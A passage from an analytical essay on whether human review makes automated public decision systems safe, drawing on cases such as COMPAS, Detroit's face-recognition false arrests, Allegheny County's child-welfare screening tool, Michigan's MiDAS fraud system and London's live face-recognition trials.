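Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had refused a brief from its developer, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Yet they expected trial judges to give the scores appropriate weight. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, now has a page titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*. The page quotes the condition that judges use the tool properly, but its title shows how a conditional approval can be used as an endorsement.

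### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. According to the Metro Times, they accused him of stealing watches based on two blurry surveillance photos. Face recognition software had wrongly matched the thief's image to Williams's driving licence. Green calls it the first known arrest in the United States due to a faulty face match.

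Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators for following an improper process. The police chief told *60 Minutes* that face recognition had not failed, and blamed "a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but puts more of the responsibility on the companies and the chief. They had introduced technology that was poorly tested and known to be less accurate on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

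The detective had more control than most people in Elish's cases, since nothing stopped him from looking for other evidence. Williams's lawsuit alleged that he misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it. Both accounts can be true, but a later false arrest counts against the police chief's version, since blaming one careless detective gives no reason to expect another such arrest. In August 2023 the ACLU of Michigan learned of this arrest, the third in Detroit, of a woman who was eight months pregnant. It had followed a nearly identical pattern, and the city announced changes to its policy only after the case became public.

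### Whether imperfect review is better than none

If an agency will use a system regardless, human review that catches only a small share of errors is still worth keeping as long as it removes more errors than it adds. Green agrees that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He would let software decide largely by itself only where the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests have shown that the software is trustworthy. In those cases, he thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

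His argument, though, is about whether to adopt the system at all. If an agency adopts a system only because the promise of review has calmed its critics, the right comparison is with the process that the system replaced. Imagine that caseworkers alone get 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and that a cheaper system gets 500 wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the system's errors and wrongly change 2% of its right outputs bring the total down to 440. Review helps, but the public is still worse off than it was with caseworkers alone. If the caseworkers had got 900 wrong, however, the same system with the same review would be a large improvement, and rejecting it because the review was imperfect would leave more people with wrong decisions.

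Review can also remove most of a system's errors without making the system fit for use. Green reports that Detroit's police chief put the face recognition system's error rate at 96%. If that rate applies to the matches that reach investigators, 96 of every 100 are false. Investigators who rejected 60% of the false matches and 2% of the true ones would accept about 42 of every 100, and about 38 of those would be false. They would have to reject about 96% of the false matches for half of the matches they accepted to be true.

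The argument's weakest claim is that the promise of human review leads agencies to adopt automated systems. Green shows that agencies and vendors use review to defend their systems. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. But this doesn't show that they would have given up the systems without that defense. The psychology behind the claim has some support. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a person was in the loop.

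### Whether the objection survives good review

Green presents the second flaw as a result of the first, but he also says it would remain even if reviewers were excellent. Whether it would depends on which harm is at issue.

If reviewers reliably caught errors, people's sense of security would be justified. Leaders would also shift blame less often, because there would be fewer wrong decisions. But they could still point to the reviewer whenever an error got through, and Green thinks this protects them from having to answer for adopting the system at all.

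The objection that human review legitimizes automated systems would apply in full even if reviewers caught every error. They would stop police from arresting the wrong person after a false face match, but not surveillance that correctly identifies everyone. Green expects good review to make such systems harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to mistakes. This is a serious point, but it needs a separate argument that the system is unjust even when it is accurate. Without that argument, the system deserves the legitimacy that good review gives it. It's hard to see what objection would remain to software that calculates a food benefit correctly.

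Under a settlement in June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to stop holding identity line-ups based solely on a face recognition lead. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years. Williams welcomed the safeguards but told reporters that "what we would like for them to do is not use it at all", according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024). The ACLU, which represented him, took the same view. Its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls any police use "deeply problematic", but also calls the new rules the best in the nation. Detroit's police can now quote that praise without the objection. Refusing the settlement would have avoided this, but it would have left the next person in Williams's position with less protection.

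### Designing for fallible reviewers

Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that institutions should assume from the start that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, such as too little time or a financial interest in the result. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because democracies are built on distrust, with elections, courts and divided powers in case officials fail. Laux applies this principle to the people who take part in a decision and to those who correct decisions afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies.

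| Laux's principle | What it would mean for human review | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Agencies show that overseers are competent | Nobody agrees on a benchmark for values such as fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on one client | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
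| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies check one another | Power may move to a less expert body |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal, and perhaps sue | They need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Agencies publish how reviewers work and perform | Ordinary citizens must be able to understand it |

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Laux argues that this may guard against bad incentives, but that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements. Laux would add a third if accuracy is the aim.

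This design answers part of Green's objection. An appeal body can correct what a hurried caseworker missed, and published performance figures would make it harder for an agency to claim a protection it doesn't have. However, Laux expects every principle that applies to improve reviewers' incentives, but is less certain about the effects on their competence, which rotating auditors may reduce. The principles would therefore help more with the Polish managers who forbade overrides than with a judge who cannot tell whether a risk score is wrong. These expectations rest on reasoning, since Laux did not test the principles on real reviewers.

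Laux also raises the possibility of holding overseers liable when they fail through intent or negligence, as doctors already are. That could make reviewers more careful, but it could also give legal force to the moral crumple zone, in which people are blamed for the failures of a system they have little control over. Green would limit this risk by making reviewers' accountability depend on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm at all and whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to catch its mistakes.

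## Whether a review step can be proved before use

Green's objection to human review would be much weaker if agencies could show, before launch, that their reviewers catch errors. Green wants agencies to try, and would keep a system out of use until they succeed. The opposing view is that a review step exists only once real officials are handling real cases, so any earlier test measures something else. An agency that takes this view will launch first and monitor afterwards, so the people whose cases come early bear the risk that the review doesn't work.

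### Green's sequence

Green wants an agency to justify each algorithm in a written report before adopting it. The report has to explain why the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave people to decide alone. Otherwise the agency must show that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve when they use it. He proposes an order for doing this:

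1. Developers recruit laypeople, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and study how they use the algorithm in a laboratory setting. The aim is to find out where the collaboration breaks down and to try remedies.
2. Practitioners, such as judges or caseworkers, use the algorithm in a laboratory study, with the remedies that worked best for laypeople.
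3. The agency publishes its report, including a plan for monitoring, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it.
4. After launch, the agency monitors how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

For the approval step, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval before using it. The agency bears the burden of proof throughout, and Green assumes by default that oversight does not work until someone shows that it does.

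The study with laypeople gives the weakest evidence in this sequence. Raees and Papangelis caution that studies with crowd workers capture only a general notion of how people decide with AI. An experienced caseworker knows what a normal pay stub looks like, but most online recruits don't. Green accepts that developers could skip this step and defends it mainly because it is quick and allows many more participants. The step seems best suited to ruling out bad designs.

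Waiting for proof can also lead to more wrong decisions. In an earlier example, caseworkers alone got 900 of 10,000 decisions wrong, while a system with imperfect review got 440 wrong. If the agency decides 10,000 cases a month, a six-month delay means 2,760 extra wrong decisions. But if the caseworkers had got only 400 wrong, six months of using the system would have added 240 wrong decisions. An agency that has tested nothing doesn't know whether waiting would cause errors or prevent them.

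### What current rules ask for

Green wrote in 2022 that "no policies require pre-deployment evaluations of human-algorithm collaborations". Rules for US federal agencies now require some of this evaluation. An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, agencies must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and compare its expected benefit with that of their existing process. They must also train and periodically assess the staff who operate it.

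An agency could meet these requirements by measuring how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct, but the memorandum does not require this. An agency without access to the system's code or data, for instance, may test the system by sending it queries and looking at the outputs, which involves no reviewers. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where it can. A federal agency can therefore try a review step on real cases before it has any evidence that the step works.

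The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the draft makes explicit that adding a person who cannot overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class. This closes a loophole, but it does not address whether a reviewer who can overturn an output will notice that it is wrong.

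### Errors that nobody has seen yet

The argument that a review step can be tested only in use rests on five claims: nobody yet knows what errors the system will make, reviewers behave differently in a test, a test lacks the pressures of a real office, trust in the system takes months to form, and the right answer may arrive late or never. Each claim is at least partly true, but not all of them support launching the system before testing the review step.

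A test of a review step needs wrong outputs for reviewers to catch, and experimenters often invent them. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI system, which may not reproduce how a real system and its users behave. Reviewers who catch an invented wage of $90,000 in a food benefits claim may still miss a plausible wage entered for the wrong month.

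Software, unlike a reviewer, can do its real job without affecting anyone. In a shadow run, an agency runs the system on real cases without acting on its decisions, then shows its mistakes to reviewers. This works well for common errors but less well for rare ones. If one kind of error affects one claim in 2,000, a shadow run of 1,000 claims has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it, and a run of 5,000 has about an 8% chance. Other errors may appear only after launch, for instance if applicants learn which answers improve their chances and change what they write. But a live office can overlook new errors too, because it learns only of the ones somebody catches.

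### Reviewers who know they are in a test

People in a test may look more carefully than usual, or they may care less because nothing depends on the result. Studies of breast cancer screening have found both better and worse performance in tests than in actual practice.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. None reported noticing that these cases were unusual, and they missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in routine work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

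*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory, and found the opposite. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. So a laboratory test can make reviewers look better or worse than they are at work. Both studies are about finding cancers in images rather than correcting a system's wrong outputs, so the size of either gap may not carry over to a benefits office.

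Evans and colleagues attribute their gap mainly to rarity. About 1% of the cases in the clinic had cancer, compared with half in the laboratory, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. They doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should care more about patients who seem real. If rarity is the cause, a laboratory can reproduce it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

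Rarity may not explain the whole gap, however. Greater reluctance to flag cancer would also have led the radiologists in the clinic to raise fewer false alarms, and their false alarm rate did fall from 27% to 20%, although the difference was not statistically significant. But if their ability to distinguish images with cancer from those without, measured by d′ in signal detection theory, had stayed the same, a shift in caution of that size would have raised the share of missed cancers from 12% to about 17%, not the observed 30%. That ability seems to have been lower as well, perhaps because they ended their search sooner, though 50 cancers are too few to be confident about this.

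A realistic test also takes a lot of work. Evans and colleagues considered it prohibitive to have radiologists read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. Testing is more manageable for a benefits system that gets 5% of its cases wrong. A test with 50 wrong outputs would need 1,000 cases, or about 167 hours at ten minutes per case. If the system gets 1% wrong, the same test would need 5,000 cases and about 833 hours.

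### The pressures of a live office

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly instead of examining them. A reviewer who reads every file carefully in a two-hour experiment may stop doing so on the job, when 40 more files are waiting.

Interviews with software developers show how a test could miss this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee AI agents that write code. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An experiment that asks developers to find mistakes in code would measure how well they read code, but wouldn't show that they often skip reading it at work. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company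 as the researchers, so the interviews can't show how common such shortcuts are.

Because an agency chooses its own caseloads and targets, it can run a trial with the planned number of cases per day, the planned target and the form that caseworkers will have to fill in to justify an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that its workshops, in which experts checked an AI system's work by grading a set of tests, involved no direct time pressure, but other trials could include it. Some problems can be found without a trial. When Gaube and colleagues used a template to document the oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that its two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

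The consequences staff face for disagreeing with the system are harder to reproduce in a trial. A trial can include the override form, but probably not the manager who asks six months later why one caseworker overrides so often. A test run by outside researchers would probably have missed the Polish managers who forbade overrides. A live test in a few offices might have revealed the problem, but only if some of those offices had such managers.

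### Trust that forms over months and answers that come late

New users may check everything and then relax after a hundred correct outputs, or lose confidence after one memorable mistake. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that real oversight involves repeated sessions over longer periods, which may reveal further problems, and calls for studies that follow people over time. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms can change over time, one reason he wants monitoring after launch.

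If reviewers' behaviour keeps changing, there is good reason to distrust a test that lasts an afternoon, but also an early live result, because the catch rate in the third month of use is a poor guide to the rate in the thirtieth. This is a reason to measure repeatedly, which can start before launch as easily as after it. A trial could also last several months, though few agencies would want to pay staff that long for work that doesn't affect decisions.

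For some decisions, the right answer appears late or never. A child may come to harm a year after the authorities decide not to investigate the family. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether release would have been safe. Langer and colleagues add that some aims have no clear reference answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

When right answers take time to emerge, testers can still check a review step before launch by using old cases whose answers are now known. Live cases don't have answers yet, so the delay is a poor reason to test in use instead. Evans and colleagues used old cases of cancer confirmed by biopsy, along with normal mammograms from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The method works less well for bail, because old files show what happened only to the defendants whom judges released.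 If the right answer never emerges, neither an experiment nor live monitoring can measure a catch rate.

### Being able to catch an error and catching it

These premises still leave a narrower limit on advance testing. Testing can show that reviewers are able to catch a given error, but it may not show that they will catch it in routine work. This distinction applies to each of the five preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list for successful monitoring and intervention. The examples below are from an imagined benefits office.

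| Precondition | What a test before use can show | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information is available | Whether the file includes a pay stub that contradicts the output | Whether busy staff go on collecting pay stubs |
| The reviewer detects it | Whether reviewers spot the contradiction | Whether they open the file when many more are waiting |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | Whether they know that it makes the output wrong | Whether they explain it away once they trust the system |
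| The reviewer is able to act | Whether they have the authority and skill to override | Whether they are willing to |
| The intervention is feasible | How long an override takes | Whether the workload leaves that much time |

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If caseworkers can't find a type of error when they have plenty of time and have been warned to expect mistakes, they are unlikely to find it when they are busy. Even this is not certain, because Gur and colleagues found that professionals sometimes do better in their normal surroundings.

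An agency whose reviewers pass a laboratory test can at least work out how large a drop in their catch rate it could tolerate. Suppose that the system gets 5% of cases wrong, and that in the laboratory reviewers catch 60% of these errors and wrongly change 2% of correct outputs. If the wrongful override rate stays the same in live work, review still reduces errors as long as reviewers catch more than 38% of them. In Evans and colleagues' study, the radiologists found 88% of the cancers in the laboratory and 70% in routine work, about four-fifths as many. A similar drop would reduce the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to about 48%, so review would still reduce errors. If the system got only 4% of cases wrong, however, 48% would be about the break-even point, and the laboratory result would not justify launching.

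### Checklists and experiments

Whoever enforces Article 14 of the AI Act will have to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight. Langer and colleagues compare what proving it with a checklist or an experiment would involve.

An auditor using a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been told that people tend to over-trust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap and resembles the way auditors already check other products. But an office could pass every item even if nobody there catches any errors. The list also has no natural end, since it could also cover the skills overseers need or the longest shift they may work.

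In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output. Such experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a reliable answer often takes several studies. Results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, because software updates and staff changes could each make an old result obsolete.

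Recent proposals for checking compliance with the AI Act tend to rely on checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions for hiring software, such as whether its design keeps a human in control of individual decisions and whether oversight measures were designed in before the product went on sale. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that assessors confirm that a person can take control at any time, and assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. An assessor can confirm the override by pressing a button, but would need something close to an experiment with the operators to properly establish whether they can supervise the system.

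Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This condition seems too weak, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would make more sense to require an experiment wherever mistakes do serious harm, and to rely on checklists elsewhere. Langer and colleagues also worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. That is a reason to set a minimum catch rate before launch, even if the agency can only measure the actual rate later.

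### Testing in rounds

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, concludes that effective oversight "can only be achieved iteratively", so an agency should evaluate its review step, change it and evaluate it again. A working group on hiring software added that the design must be continually updated as new problems arise.

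The report doesn't say that the early rounds must involve real claimants, so it doesn't necessarily support launching first. A group on technical challenges recommended sandboxes (closed test environments) and simulations alongside long-term evaluation. Another group, on evaluation, proposed comparing the system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring how long interventions take. An agency can start on most of this before launch. Green's sequence also has rounds. He tests remedies on laypeople, then on practitioners, and keeps monitoring afterwards. He disagrees with the launch-first view mainly about what an agency may do before it has the results.

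The seminar's legal group pointed out that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. An experiment can show that reviewers catch 60% of errors, and arithmetic can show that this is better than no review, but people still have to judge whether it is good enough for families who depend on the payments. Green's public approval step is partly for making that judgement.

### What the dispute turns on

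How long agencies should delay a launch to get proof that review works depends first on how reviewers perform in live systems. If reviewers usually catch the errors they have evidence of, agencies that launched without proof have probably done less harm than Green fears. If they usually miss those errors, launching on the assumption that review will work is hard to defend.

Advance testing is useful only to the extent that its results predict performance in live work. Catch rates can differ between the two, as long as the difference is consistent. If reviewers' catch rate at work were reliably about four-fifths of their rate in experiments, an agency could allow for the difference. But the results of the mammography studies conflict even on whether performance is better in the laboratory or in the clinic.

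The stability of the catch rate matters to both sides. If the rate holds for years, a single careful test would be very useful, whether an agency ran it before or after launch. If the rate changes within months as reviewers grow used to the system or developers update it, a good result from the first live year would become outdated about as quickly as one from the laboratory.

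## Whether reviewers catch errors in live systems

Agencies rarely learn how many errors their reviewers catch, because most live cases have no known correct answer to compare against. Much of the direct evidence emerges by accident, such as when a fault makes software display wrong scores and someone later works out the right ones, or when a scandal forces an agency to reopen thousands of old decisions. A few field experiments address the related question of how much a system's output changes officials' decisions.

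### Reviewers who can see the right data

The most encouraging result comes from the 2020 evaluation of the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending a social worker to investigate the family. The call worker can also search county records on everyone involved, including past child-welfare cases and criminal history. Those records contain hundreds of data items, so in August 2016 the county introduced its screening tool to condense them into one number.

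*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the tool makes two predictions for each child. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The software converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child on the call. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker also sees a "mandatory screen-in" label. The worker can still screen the call out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

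Some time after the launch, it emerged that queries to the live database had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers could therefore study real calls about children in which trained staff had seen a wrong score, which would have been unethical to arrange on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. After they excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation, 11,802 referrals remained, each of which could concern several children.

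Workers screened in 66% of the calls that carried a mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, although each override needed a supervisor's agreement.

Workers did better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They screened in calls that should have had a mandatory label about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, workers clearly corrected for the error only in the top band. In the middle bands, a family with an inflated score was about as likely to face an investigation as a family with a correct score.

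The researchers do not explain this difference. The need for a supervisor's approval is an unlikely reason, because it applied in the top band, where workers did correct inflated scores. Workers may find it easier to notice a record of past abuse that a low score does not reflect than to notice that nothing supports a high score.

How good these results are depends on what counts as an error. After the launch, workers screened in about 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, so they overrode roughly 29% of the right labels as well as 43% of the wrong ones. If the corrected label is treated as the right answer, the workers were poor at telling right labels from wrong ones. Their d′ would be about 0.4, compared with 2.3 for the imaginary reviewers in the first section, and their overrides would reduce errors only if more than 40% of the labels were wrong.

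The corrected label is only a better-calculated prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that risk is one factor among several and that the county does not expect workers to follow the score every time. A worker who screened out a correctly labelled call may have known that a colleague had visited the family the week before. The study therefore shows that workers' decisions tracked the corrected score better than the faulty one, but not that the decisions were right.

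The families' later outcomes provide a partial check on the call workers' decisions. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. The call workers seem to have found families who needed attention. But nobody visited the families whose calls they screened out, so the study's data cannot show how many children they missed.

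A worker who ignored the score and read the records would have produced much the same pattern, because the correct score is a summary of those records. Workers did not ignore the score completely, since after the launch they screened in 71% of the calls that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%. But the researchers could not reproduce the fault for earlier calls, so they could not tell how workers would have handled the same kinds of calls without seeing a wrong score. The workers may have detected errors, or they may have relied on their own judgement throughout and given the score a little weight.

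It probably helped that hotline workers could still open the records that the model had misread, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. They also suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that the workers compensated for wrong scores without realising the software was broken. Reviewers can apparently correct many errors case by case without alerting the agency that the software needs fixing.

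Later research in the same county also suggests that staff exercised independent judgment. A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with those the tool alone would have made. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, workers narrowed the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children from 20% to 9%. Distrust may partly explain the workers' independence. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites interviews in which the county's call screeners said they had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. Some made a collaborative game of working out how it behaved. Distrust is useful when a score is wrong, but it would probably also lead workers to discount some correct scores.

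### Staff who apply the system's own rules

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud by benefit claimants. When the wages an employer had reported did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS treated claimants as having committed fraud if they did not answer within 10 or 14 days, or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty.

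The Michigan agency's software made some fraud findings alone and referred other claims to staff. After lawsuits and federal criticism, the agency re-examined both kinds, which produced official error rates for findings made with and without a person. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of 22,589 findings that the computer started and then referred to an investigator. These totals cover findings between October 2013 and August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. A better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked just over 20,000 of the computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

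The 22,589 cases include only claimants who still ended up with a fraud finding. They leave out any claimants whom an investigator cleared, the cases in which review worked, so the figures do not show that investigators caught about half of the errors.

The published figures don't show whether investigators caught errors. If 85% of the cases that reached investigators were false alarms, the same share as among the computer-only findings, they would have had to clear about 86% of the innocent claimants to bring that share down to 44%, assuming they cleared nobody who was guilty. But if the software sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were false alarms to begin with, they may have caught no errors. The figures do show that the agency later withdrew more than four in ten of the fraud findings that investigators left standing.

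The reasons for the reversals show why an attentive investigator could still get so many wrong. About halfway through re-examining the cases with staff involvement, the agency published a breakdown in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017):

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
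| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging wages over a quarter can make an honest claimant look dishonest. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining seven weeks. Spread over the quarter, those wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. Averaging was agency policy until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who followed the policy would have confirmed the false finding in good faith.

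In another 22.5% of reversals, the deciding information was not available when the agency made its decision. Staff could perhaps have caught the mistake under the existing rules, using the file they had, in only the 5% of cases without any overpayment. Automation bias therefore probably explains few of the investigators' errors, most of which resulted from problems with the rules and the evidence.

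According to the court, staff who made a fraud decision used the same "logic trees" as the computer, which required them to find fraud whenever a claimant had not replied. The trees could not establish whether the claimant had intended to deceive, which is the difference between fraud and a mistake, so having a person apply them added little.

Even when the agency attributed a decision to an examiner, that attribution could be doubtful. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the log marked the final steps as "batch", the label for an automatic change, and they took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency can't calculate how often its reviewers catch errors if it can't tell from its own records whether a person made a decision.

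Management may also have made reviewers less likely to disagree with the system. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalty too harsh. It recommended that an examiner review the system's suggested decisions and that a manager approve any decision against the suggestion. The court's opinion does not show that the agency adopted the approval step. Allegheny had a similar rule for its highest scores, and workers there still overrode a third of the labels, so an approval step does not always stop people from disagreeing.

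Staff did eventually get the automatic findings stopped, though not by correcting individual cases. According to a later opinion in the same lawsuit from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, employees told the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, and the director had the feature switched off around August 2015. The agency's policy head, Stephen Geskey, testified to having advised against the fraud logic trees earlier, without success. Michigan's staff seem to have been better at noticing that the overall pattern was wrong than at correcting wrong findings against particular claimants, roughly the reverse of what happened in Allegheny.

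Review on request did not make up for this either. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), state law gave claimants up to five further chances for review: a redetermination by the agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a rehearing, an appeal commission and the state courts. Yet claimants resolved only 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. Many learned of the finding after the deadline to appeal because the agency made errors in notifying them.

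### Reviewers in a hurry

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned people walking past, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. When the software reported a match, officers compared the two images and decided whether colleagues on the street should stop the person. Fussey and Murray observed the last six trials from start to finish for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

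Officers rejected 16 of the 42 matches analysed as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 matches were wrong and eight were right.

The officers caught at most about 53% of the false matches. That figure assumes that all 16 matches they rejected were false and that all four people they lost were correct matches. Nobody checked the identity of anyone the officers let go, so the true rate could be lower, and how often they rejected correct matches is unknown. Nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong person. They accepted 62% of the matches when only 19% had proved correct, which is the basis for Green's statement that police judged matches correct at three times the actual rate.

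Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene" among the officers. The setting encouraged this, because a person on the watchlist would be gone within moments, while an officer who stopped the wrong person could quickly find out and let them go. The officers may have treated the stop itself as the real check, which is understandable but puts the burden of checking on passers-by.

These trials could have produced unusually good evidence about human review, because they were a limited live test in which the correct answer was quickly available for everyone the police stopped. But the police concentrated on the software's technical performance. Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for learning how useful it was in police work, and their own observations cover just 42 matches, enough for only a rough estimate.

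The software now appears to make far fewer false matches. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025, none of which led to an arrest, and says that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. These figures are little help in judging how well officers catch false alerts, because the force does not say how many of the 12 people they stopped. A wrongful stop is an error that review failed to catch, even if it ends without an arrest.

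Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was stopped in this way in central London after the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. An officer comparing photographs of the two brothers may have had little chance of seeing the mistake, even with plenty of time. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy in the High Court of Justice in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The court upheld the policy in April 2026, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

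ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and the doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna has disputed ProPublica's portrayal of the process. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, and they must have caught almost none of the errors that required reading them.

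Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that patients win 90% of their appeals against denials involving nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. People sometimes cite this figure when discussing the denials described above, but those came from a different insurer. The figure also covers only denials that patients appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so even if the figure were proven, it would not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong.

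### Judges who depart from risk scores

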